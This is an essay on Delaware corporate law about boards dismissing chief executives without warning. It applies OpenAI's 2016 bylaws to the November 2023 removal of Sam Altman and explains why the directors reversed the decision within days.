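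By July 2001 the company could not meet its payroll. The two independent directors found an investor, Ira Reich, who refused to invest unless Adlerstein resigned. On 2 July they secretly discussed the dismissal with Reich. On 5 July one of them asked Adlerstein to attend a special meeting on 9 July, and they secretly spoke with Reich again before it took place. Adlerstein knew the meeting would cover the company's urgent need for cash, but he did not know about Reich's offer or the plan to dismiss him.

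At the meeting, the other two directors handed Adlerstein Reich's terms, under which he would lose control. He rejected the terms and said he could not provide the money himself. The other two approved the deal and dismissed him. Reich's investment vehicle now held a majority of the votes, and it removed Adlerstein from the board by written consent.

The court invalidated the directors' actions even though it accepted that they had acted in good faith and that the company needed money quickly. It also found that they had called the meeting properly and that no rule required them to circulate an agenda. But Adlerstein could have used his voting power to change the board before it met if he had been warned, and the directors had kept him uninformed to prevent that. The court stressed that he was entitled to warning only because he was both a director and the controlling stockholder.

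The court relied on *Koch v. Stearn*, a 1992 decision in favour of another chief executive with majority control. The Delaware Supreme Court had vacated that decision after the executive resigned during the appeal, so it no longer had force as precedent. In *Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems* (2007), the Court of Chancery extended the idea to a chief executive who did not control the vote. As an alternative ground for its decision, it reasoned that Fogel could have called a special stockholder meeting and asked stockholders to replace the directors.

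Laster thinks all of this is wrong. He notes that bylaws often let the chair or chief executive call such a meeting, so under *Fogel*'s reasoning many boards could never surprise the person they were dismissing. He asks of *Adlerstein* how "nothing plus nothing somehow requires directors to facilitate their own removal". He also objects that directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, and that helping one large holder defeat an independent majority may harm everyone else.

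### OptimisCorp and Bäcker

Alan Morelli ran OptimisCorp, a physical therapy company, and had a contractual right to designate five of its nine directors. An internal investigation into sexual harassment found against him, and in October 2012 the board dismissed him at a special meeting. It also tried to amend the stockholders' agreement to take away his right to choose a majority of the board. A court order returned him to office five weeks later, and a settlement invalidated the amendment. Morelli then sued four of the directors for damages.

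In 2015 the Court of Chancery ruled against Morelli. It found that he had expected the meeting to be about his dismissal and had come prepared to fight it. It also refused to follow *Adlerstein*, reasoning that a right to advance warning would make him a "super-director" who could overrule the board.

In *Optimiscorp, et al. v. Waite, et al* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result because Morelli had not proved any further loss, but it distanced itself from the reasoning. Leo Strine, the chief justice, wrote that the central question was whether every director is entitled to "fair and non-misleading notice of the agenda for a special meeting". He did not want to encourage factions to develop "Pearl Harbor-like plans" against management. If a warned chief executive installed loyal directors, they would have their own duties, and courts could act against disloyal ones. The order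 did not say whether *Adlerstein* was right. The court was more concerned about the amendment to the stockholders' agreement, which some directors appeared to have concealed, than about the dismissal, which Morelli had anticipated.

Five years later the court considered a surprise vote organized by a former chief executive. The board of QLess had dismissed Alex Bäcker in June 2019, but he kept his seat as a director. His successor, Kevin Grauman, was due to join the board at a meeting on 15 November. The day before, the independent director resigned, which left Bäcker and his father with two of the three votes. Bäcker secretly prepared resolutions to dismiss Grauman and make himself chief executive again. He also emailed the board, asking Grauman to circulate the meeting materials "so that we may all do our homework". Anderson, the third director, joined the call, which gave the meeting a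 quorum, and the Bäckers passed the resolutions over his objections.

The Court of Chancery invalidated the votes, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in January 2021. Montgomery-Reeves found the email deceptive because Bäcker already knew that the board would not consider those materials. The Bäckers argued that the rule against deception did not apply to regular meetings, but the court saw no reason to exempt them. The court did not require the Bäckers to announce their plans in advance, and the trial judge had remarked that the case against them would have been weaker if they had only kept their plans secret.

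The Bäckers also argued that Anderson had stayed throughout and voted against them, which under *Koch* could have made the vote valid, but they raised this too late for the Supreme Court to consider it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2021) thought the investors might have lost if the Bäckers had raised the argument properly at trial.

### Where the law stands in 2026

Laster's April 2026 opinion upheld the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, chief executive of the Market Basket supermarket chain. One of his complaints was that the independent directors had raised matters at two regular meetings without warning all the other directors. Laster held that their silence was lawful. Demoulas had to show a false statement that the matters would not come up, or a partial statement that implied they would not, and he could show neither.

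The directors had also formed a committee that excluded one director because they believed he would pass information to Demoulas. The committee then suspended Demoulas. Laster accepted the exclusion because the directors' belief was rational. He warned that a director might have a strong claim if a committee took over the board's work for a long time, but this exclusion had lasted five months and the reason for it had remained valid. A majority that fears a leak can sometimes plan a dismissal without telling every director, if it can explain why it left someone out.

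Laster argues that *Adlerstein* and similar cases should now be considered overruled. In his view, the Supreme Court's 2021 opinion recast them as cases about deception, although he finds little deception in their facts. But Laster is a trial judge, and the 2021 opinion cited *Adlerstein* with approval. A board that wants to dismiss a chief executive with voting control still runs a legal risk if it hides its plan so that the executive can't use that control.

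The Supreme Court has also not settled what happens when directors break a notice requirement in the bylaws. At Klaassen's trial, Laster classed such votes as void, but Jacobs declined to approve or disapprove that rule. By 2026 Laster was describing votes held without notice as voidable "in modern parlance", which would mean that an excluded director could lose a good claim by accepting the result. Directors who discover the mistake would do better to vote again than to confirm the old decision. In a 1998 case that Jacobs describes, the Court of Chancery refused to let a board ratify a resolution it had passed without notifying one director.

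### Three invented dismissals

A hypothetical Delaware company has a five-seat board made up of the chief executive and four outside directors. Its bylaws require two days' notice of special meetings, but the notice need not state a purpose. The chief executive owns few shares.

If the outside directors say nothing about their plan and dismiss her at the regular quarterly meeting, the vote is valid. In November 2024, the Court of Chancery upheld a similar dismissal at a company called Lithos. The chief executive had circulated his own agenda for a regular meeting and was working through it when the other directors raised his dismissal. If the outside directors instead called a special meeting with a notice that mentioned only the budget, she could argue that the notice had misled her, as at Altumind. If she held 60% of the votes and they stayed silent to stop her from replacing them, *Adlerstein*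 would support her even at a special meeting with a lawful notice.

Now suppose that two of the outside directors have resigned. The remaining two need her to attend, because a quorum is still three. She asks whether the board will discuss her job, and one of them says no. She attends, and they dismiss her by two votes to one. A court could set the vote aside, because the lie produced the quorum. She would have to act quickly. If she spent the next six months as a paid adviser to her successor, she would probably lose for the same reason as Klaassen. Her claim would be harder to win if all five seats were filled, because the other four directors could have met without her. She would need to show that the lie had harmed her in some other way, such as leaving her unprepared to answer the case against her.

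Suppose that a board's four outside directors hold a special meeting by video without telling the chief executive, who is also a director. They have a quorum and vote four to nil to remove her, but the vote is open to challenge because she was a director and received no notice. If she had not been on the board, she would have had no right to notice, and the same vote would have been valid. The four can correct the mistake by giving every director two days' notice and voting again. She can use those two days to argue her case, and if she holds a majority of the shareholder votes, she may be able to replace all four directors before they meet.

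## OpenAI's 2016 bylaws and the vote of November 2023

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the rest of the organisation, had six directors, and four of them, the smallest possible majority, dismissed Sam Altman. HackerNoon's *Microsoft's shadow looms over OpenAI* (2024), which reprints part of a lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk, names the six. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever joined the independent directors in dismissing Altman.

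Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, four directors could dismiss the chief executive at a meeting or by signing written consents. They would have had to notify Altman and Brockman before holding a meeting, or remove both men from the board before acting by written consent. The public evidence fits written consent better than a meeting, but this is an inference because the bylaws in force in November 2023 do not appear to be public.

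### What the 2016 bylaws provide

The bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016. They are attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which California's charity registry received in August 2017.

Article II makes the directors the nonprofit's only members. Anyone who joins the board becomes a member, and membership ends automatically when they leave. As members, the directors elect the board, can remove any director at any time with or without cause, set the number of seats (up to seven) and amend the bylaws. As directors, they manage the nonprofit and choose its officers. Article VI lets the board remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's rights under an employment contract.

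The bylaws follow Delaware's usual rules for decisions by written consent. Four of six members can act this way without telling the other two, but the board can do so only if every director signs.

A common press summary of these bylaws is that a majority of the board could take any action without notice. In fact, only the members have that power, and it does not extend to dismissing officers. The confusion is understandable, because the members and the directors are the same people. For a board of six, the rules work out as follows:

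| Decision | Who decides | At a meeting | By signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a director | The members | A majority of those present, after notice to all six | Any four of the six, without notice |
| Remove the chief executive | The board | A majority of those present, after notice to all six | All six |

The president or any two directors can call a special board meeting. Every director must receive notice of the date, place and time at least 48 hours ahead if notified in person, by telephone or electronically, and at least four days ahead if notified by first-class mail. The bylaws do not require the notice to state the meeting's purpose, but a court could still invalidate the vote if the notice was misleading.

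A quorum is a majority of the directors then in office, whereas Delaware's default rule also counts vacant seats. Each director has one vote, and a majority of those present decides.

A majority of the directors in office can also delegate the board's powers to a committee of one or more directors. The bylaws' list of actions forbidden to committees does not include dismissing an officer. Committees follow the board's rules, so a committee of four could dismiss the chief executive if all four members signed the decision. But the full board would first have to create that committee, either at a meeting with notice to every director or with every director's signature. Unless a suitable committee already existed, delegation would not have kept the plan from Altman.

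Before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed a stricter separation between management and the board than its bylaws later required. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a June 2015 email in which he suggested to Musk that five people govern the new laboratory and somebody else run the team. That person, he wrote, "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". In November 2015 he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws adopted weeks later contain neither rule. They allow the chief executive to be a director and provide that the chief executive presides at board meetings.

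When OpenAI registered in California, Chris Clark was its president, and the bylaws make the president the chief executive. The registration form lists Clark, Altman and Musk as the three directors. Any two of them could have removed the third from the board by signing a consent, without telling him beforehand.

### A conflict with the certificate

The same filing contains OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from December 2015, and its seventh article provides that the corporation "shall not have any members". A certificate ranks above bylaws, so this article casts doubt on every power the bylaws give to members.

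Read literally, the two documents let nobody remove a director. The 2015 certificate rules out members, and the bylaws let the board remove a director only if the certificate permits it, which it does not. A court would probably look for a way around that result, such as the default rule that Aprill and colleagues describe, which would make OpenAI's directors its members because they elected the board. However, that rule is harder to apply where a certificate expressly excludes members, and a director removed by written consent could have raised that difficulty in court.

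OpenAI may have resolved the conflict before 2023. The certificate in the California filing gives the nonprofit's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The Verge describes a certificate among the trial exhibits that instead gives the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence) benefits all of humanity. The Verge gives that exhibit the 2015 filing date, but the different wording suggests that it is a later version. The Verge does not describe any provisions about members in the exhibit.

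### Four votes out of six

The steps that the 2016 bylaws would have required of the four directors in November 2023 are inferred from the text.

To dismiss Altman at a meeting, two of the four would have called a special meeting and emailed all six directors at least 48 hours ahead. If everyone attended and Altman and Brockman voted against, the motion would have passed four to two. Altman and Brockman could not have blocked the meeting by staying away, because the other four were a quorum. With only those four present, three votes would have been enough.

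The four risked Altman using the 48 hours to persuade one of them to change sides. With all six directors present, the vote would have been three to three and the motion would have failed. He could not have used the time to replace the board, as a chief executive with a majority of a company's votes might, because OpenAI, Inc. had no stockholders and he and Brockman could supply only two of the four signatures needed to remove a director.

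To dismiss him by written consent, the four would have had to act in this order:

1. As members, the four sign a consent that removes Altman and Brockman from the board. Both men stop being directors and members, and nobody has to warn them.
2. The four are now the entire board. As directors, they sign a unanimous consent that removes Altman as chief executive and appoints a successor.

If the board's consent took effect while Altman and Brockman were still directors, it would lack two of the six required signatures and would be invalid.

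The four would also have had to deliver the members' consent to the nonprofit's registered office, its principal place of business or its secretary. In 2015 the registered office was the address of a commercial agent in Wilmington, Delaware, so they could have delivered a paper copy there without involving anyone who worked for Altman. Electronic consents were less convenient, because they could be delivered to the principal place of business or the secretary only if the board had already passed a resolution approving this.

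The plan would have failed if the four had removed only Altman from the board. The five remaining directors, including Brockman, would all have had to sign any board consent. If Brockman had refused, the four would have had to give him 48 hours' notice of a meeting. They could have won that vote four to one, but Altman would have remained chief executive for two more days. He would probably also have known about the plan, because Delaware law requires prompt notice to members who did not sign a consent.

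The 2016 bylaws therefore offer a procedural explanation for why the directors removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay on as president, which otherwise looks odd. This may not have been their reason, since Sutskever had given the independent directors separate written criticisms of Brockman.

The four could in theory have kept Brockman on the board by amending the bylaws. Only members could do this, and four signatures were enough. They could, for example, have shortened the notice period for special meetings to an hour and then called one. But a judge might well have seen that as a trick to deprive two directors of a hearing, and the simpler plan required no amendment.

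### How the four directors prepared

Much of the public evidence about the preparation comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. A federal jury in California heard the case in spring 2026.

Sutskever testified that he had weighed his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Toner testified that the process leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). In an earlier interview covered by Fortune (2024), she described how all four directors came to distrust what Altman told them.

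Sutskever gave the fullest account of the paperwork in testimony on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he first discussed Altman with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of lying to his executives and undermining them. He wanted the directors to know about the problem, and he thought dismissal was appropriate. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

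Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever's testimony suggests that Murati supplied material and he compiled it for the directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes Murati, Toner and Sutskever as documenting Altman's conduct, which could suggest that the three were working together more closely. According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Murati had written a list of complaints about Altman's management in September 2022, and he had apparently received it.

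Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. When Musk's lawyer asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he answered that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". His fear was reasonable, because the removal needed the votes of all three directors and Sutskever, and Sutskever himself joined the call for Altman's return within days of the dismissal.

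The independent directors had reason to worry about the balance of votes. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and he testified that "at least at one point" he had supported removing her or asking her to go. Under the 2016 bylaws, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman would have needed one more signature to remove her without notice. The rule that let four members remove Altman would also have let four members remove any of the independent directors.

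The memo relied heavily on Murati's word. For example, it stated that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had attributed it to Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap, and he did not speak to Jason Kwon, another executive whose views the memo described. He testified that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

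This weakened the case against Altman but would probably not have been enough to overturn the vote. The 2016 bylaws protect directors who rely in good faith on information from the nonprofit's officers and employees. This protection most helps the three independent directors, who received a long memo from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, with material from the company's chief technology officer. A challenger would have had to prove gross negligence, and could have cited Sutskever's view that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

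The independent directors could also readily answer any claim that they had acted for personal gain. Aprill and colleagues note that most of the directors who removed Altman held no interest in OpenAI's commercial companies. Sutskever held equity, but the dismissal put its value at risk, and he testified that he had not worried about losing it.

### The vote and the calls

On Thursday 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. OpenAI announced the decision the next day.

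Brockman described the calls in a post on X that Friday evening. He wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman on Thursday night to arrange a call at noon on Friday. Every director except Brockman was on it. Sutskever told Altman he was being fired and the news would be out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman, and a few minutes later Brockman learned on a second call that he was losing his board seat but keeping his job. Fortune (2023) also reported that Brockman had not known about the meeting.

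If the board made its decision on the noon call, it broke the notice rule in the 2016 bylaws. Altman had less than a day's warning of the call, and Brockman had none. Altman might have waived notice by joining without objecting that the meeting was improper. Brockman was absent and could not have waived it that way, so the vote would have been open to challenge even though the other four directors could have outvoted him and Altman four to two.

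The document signed on Thursday makes it more likely that the four directors acted by written consent. If they had already dismissed Altman in writing, the calls only informed him and Brockman of the decision, and neither man was entitled to advance notice. Written consent would also explain why both left the board at the same time.

A document signed by four directors would have been a valid board consent only if Altman and Brockman were already off the board. Field does not describe how they lost their seats. The four may have signed a separate consent as members to remove them from the board, or the same document may have covered both the removal and the dismissal. They may also have overlooked the removal, in which case the dismissal was defective under the 2016 rules.

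Fortune reported that the board removed Brockman as a director shortly after it dismissed Altman. If the legal steps happened in that order, the board needed Brockman's signature to dismiss Altman without a meeting. But the reported order may reflect when Brockman heard the news. The other four directors could have signed everything on Thursday and told the two men separately on Friday. Delaware law also lets directors sign a consent that takes effect later, so they could have signed on Thursday and made the removals effective on Friday.

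According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati later testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the dismissal. Her complaint, like Sutskever's remark that the process was rushed, was about the quality of the board's decision-making. Neither identified a missing notice or signature. Because Altman returned within days, no court had to decide whether the dismissal was valid.

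### The missing documents

Neither the bylaws in force in November 2023 nor the full text of the document that the four directors signed appears to be public. The Verge's list of exhibits released up to 1 May 2026 includes a certificate of incorporation, tax returns and the terms offered to investors in 2018, but no bylaws or written consent from November 2023. The parties released more exhibits as the trial continued, and Field's article from later in the trial describes the signed document without reproducing it.

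OpenAI's 2016 bylaws give one person the roles of president, chief executive and presiding officer of the board. In November 2023, Altman was chief executive, while Brockman was president and chaired the board. Either OpenAI had amended its bylaws by then, or some of these titles belonged to its commercial companies and not to the nonprofit.

An amendment could have made it harder or easier for the four directors to act. New bylaws might have required a larger majority to remove a director, and then four signatures would not have been enough. An amended certificate might instead have allowed a majority of the directors to act by signature, and the four would not have needed to remove Brockman first. The public record is consistent with the 2016 rules, but it does not prove that they still applied.

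### How the nonprofit's vote bound the commercial companies

Altman ran a business worth tens of billions of dollars, and the people who dismissed him were the directors of a charity. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Aprill and colleagues explain how its authority reached the commercial companies in 2023:

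- OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, was the sole owner of a company called OpenAI GP LLC.
- OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partnership in which outside investors and employees held stakes. A general partner runs a limited partnership, and the limited partners mainly contribute money.
- OpenAI GP LLC was also the manager of OpenAI LLC, a company that OpenAI LP and Microsoft owned together. Microsoft held 49%.

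A majority of the nonprofit's board could therefore direct OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner and manager that controlled both the partnership and the company below it. The nonprofit's authority came from its control of OpenAI GP LLC and did not depend on majority ownership. Aprill and colleagues infer from one of the nonprofit's tax disclosures that its ownership interest was 50% or less. Selling more shares to investors would not by itself have changed the nonprofit's authority.

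Investors and the employees who held stakes had signed an agreement that put the partnership under the control of the nonprofit's board. The terms offered in 2018, as quoted by The Verge, included a warning that the duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". Fortune pointed out after the dismissal that the investors also could not vote to replace those directors.

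Removing Altman may have required another formal step. A vote of the nonprofit's board removes an officer of the nonprofit, but if OpenAI LLC or another commercial company employed Altman, that company also had to end his job. OpenAI GP LLC could have done this as manager, on the instructions of the same four directors. Field describes the signed document as ending Altman's employment "with OpenAI" and does not specify which company employed him. A missing company signature would have been easy to correct, because the four directors controlled every company that might have needed to sign.

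The removals also reduced the number of directors needed for later decisions. With four directors in office, the 2016 bylaws required three for a quorum. At a meeting of three, two directors could have appointed or dismissed the next chief executive, provided all four had received notice.

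## Why the dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman agreed to rehire him on 21 November 2023, four days after announcing his departure, although no one outside the board had the legal power to overrule them. Three of the four gave up their seats. By then, almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to employ them all. The two insiders who supplied most of the directors' written evidence had also called for Altman's return.

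### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November the directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. In the announcement, OpenAI promised a formal search for a permanent successor and predicted "a seamless transition".

Senior staff began to leave the same day. Greg Brockman resigned, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of research director Jakub Pachocki. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

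Over the weekend the directors seem to have discussed Altman's return while also looking for his replacement. In text messages that became public at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Altman complained that the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Field recounts that he also told Murati that Adam D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree to a new arrangement, which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected as unworkable.

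The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls that on the Saturday or Sunday, Helen Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors being far more open to it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have given the directors an experienced management team, and perhaps a way to keep Altman out even if OpenAI's own executives refused to work without him.

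On Sunday the directors issued a statement calling the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They also replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates her tenure to 17–19 November and his to 19–21 November.

Early on Monday, Nadella hired both Altman and Brockman (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter asking the directors to resign, including Sutskever, who was himself a director. By that evening Nadella was demanding changes to OpenAI's governance, saying "Surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). On Tuesday the board decided to bring Altman and Brockman back.

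### What the directors held against Altman

The directors' announcement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and no examples.

Toner told the court that the board dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight, not a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. She also doubted that the nonprofit's board still had meaningful oversight of the commercial business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

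According to Field, the alleged lies and omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership stake in its startup fund and the release of products such as ChatGPT. Outside directors learn much of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they stop believing him, they can't supervise him well, even if each falsehood is minor.

Some of the evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo was weaker than its length suggests. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review, and he realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed it. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, including the executives Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever recalled no discussion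 with the other directors about following up. Sutskever also accused Altman, from his own experience, of telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

The directors may have hurried because their majority was new and narrow. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. A few new appointments could have ended that majority. A longer inquiry would have produced better evidence, but it would also have given Altman more time to find out about the plan to remove him.

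Altman denies that he deceived anyone. He testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", and Quartz (2026) reports him saying that the board's only justification was its claim that he had been less than forthcoming.

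### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the main findings were:

- The old board acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".
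- A breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal. Worries about the safety of its products, the speed of its work, its finances or what it had told investors and other outsiders did not.
- The directors' public statement of 17 November accurately recounted their decision and their reasons.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
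- They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

The first finding is less favourable to Altman than it may sound, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, and the rules that applied to OpenAI let its directors do so without any misconduct. O'Brien and Hadero report that Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, also told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith".

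The finding about safety is compatible with McCauley's testimony and with the allegations that Altman misled the board about safety processes, although they seem to conflict. A director who believes that a chief executive has misdescribed a safety review has reason to distrust him, whether or not the product is dangerous.

OpenAI published only the summary of the report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the accusations. Sutskever testified in his deposition that the two directors who hired the firm were Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. He said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but both had gained their board seats through the reversal of the dismissal they were judging.

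The trial produced conflicting sworn testimony about whether Altman had been honest with the board, but it did not settle the question. In May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The staff letter and the share sale

More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter to the board, threatening to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. They complained mainly about process. They wrote that the way the directors acted had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company", and they objected to the board replacing Murati after two days.

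OpenAI's value depended on people who could leave at short notice, and it could not have replaced 97% of its staff while keeping its products running and its research going. The directors would still have controlled every company in the group after a mass resignation, but those companies would have had almost nobody to do the work.

The letter threatening resignation became safer to sign as more employees signed it. An engineer who resigned alone would lose colleagues and projects, but if nearly everyone moved together, each person would keep both, and staying behind would become the riskier choice. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat even easier to carry out, because nobody had to find a new job.

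Many employees also had money at stake in the pending share sale. A hypothetical employee with shares worth $2 million at the sale price could have sold some of them if the sale went ahead. If a mass departure had cut the valuation by three-quarters, her shares would have been worth $500,000, and she might have found no buyer. A job at Microsoft would have protected her salary but not necessarily the value of her shares. Altman's return was therefore her best financial outcome, whatever she thought of him. Loyalty, anger at the process and self-interest were all reasons to sign the employees' letter, so the number of signatures does not show how much each mattered.

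The employees' letter was a conditional threat to leave, and it does not show how many would have gone, because the directors gave way before anyone had to act on it. The departures of Brockman and three others on the Friday are firmer evidence of what people were willing to do, but those four were a small group unusually close to the leadership. If the board had waited, it might have found that some signatories would stay, but it would have risked losing the company.

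At least one director may have been prepared to risk OpenAI's destruction. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her position had some basis in OpenAI's structure, because the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity, not to preserve a business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he "definitely" did not think she was right in November 2023.

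Investors could also have sued the directors, although the agreements the investors had signed left them with a weak case. Even a weak claim takes time and money to defend against, and unpaid directors of a charity have little reason to accept years of litigation. Altman worried about being sued too, and in texts to Murati he wondered whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

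### Microsoft's alternative to OpenAI

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the money and computing power that OpenAI needed. It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud. Speaking generally about AI research, Sutskever said at the trial, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer".

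In the press coverage of his testimony, Nadella did not describe threatening to cut off either one, but he could also put pressure on the board by offering to hire OpenAI's staff. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff. Nadella then extended the offer to every OpenAI employee.

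Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella feared employees would leave en masse and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified. He also said that Microsoft would have kept its stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

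Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was credible because Microsoft had less to lose from OpenAI's collapse than the directors did, and might even have gained from it. In 2022 Nadella had complained to his finance chief that "all the IP is with OpenAI", meaning that Microsoft was paying for intellectual property it did not control. Moving the people who created it to a Microsoft subsidiary would have largely resolved that complaint.

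The staff's threat and Microsoft's offer reinforced each other. Without a well-funded employer ready to take everyone, hundreds of people would have had to find jobs separately. If the staff had accepted the dismissal, Microsoft would have had few people to hire and a strong interest in working with whoever ran OpenAI. Nadella appears to have cared most about keeping the team and its technology together, so he might have backed a different chief executive if the team had been willing to follow one.

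### Murati, Sutskever and the missing explanation

The directors' plan depended heavily on Murati. She had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and as interim chief executive she would have to persuade the staff to accept the decision. Instead, she was the first to sign the letter against it.

Murati and the directors disagree about what she had supported. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", Reuters reported. Murati confirmed that Altman had set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. But she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of the dismissal, according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). She feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She described her complaints as entirely about management, so she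 may have wanted the board to correct Altman but not dismiss him.

Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had refused to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" it. Toner thought Murati was the person who could do that, by telling her team how much she had influenced the directors in her conversations with them. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realizing that she could determine the outcome herself.

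Murati also used her position as interim chief executive to help Altman. In their texts, she confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. She could hire him as an employee, but only the board could make him chief executive again. The directors replaced her with Shear on the same Sunday, which makes sense if they had concluded that she was working against them. By doing so, they also lost the one successor the staff already knew.

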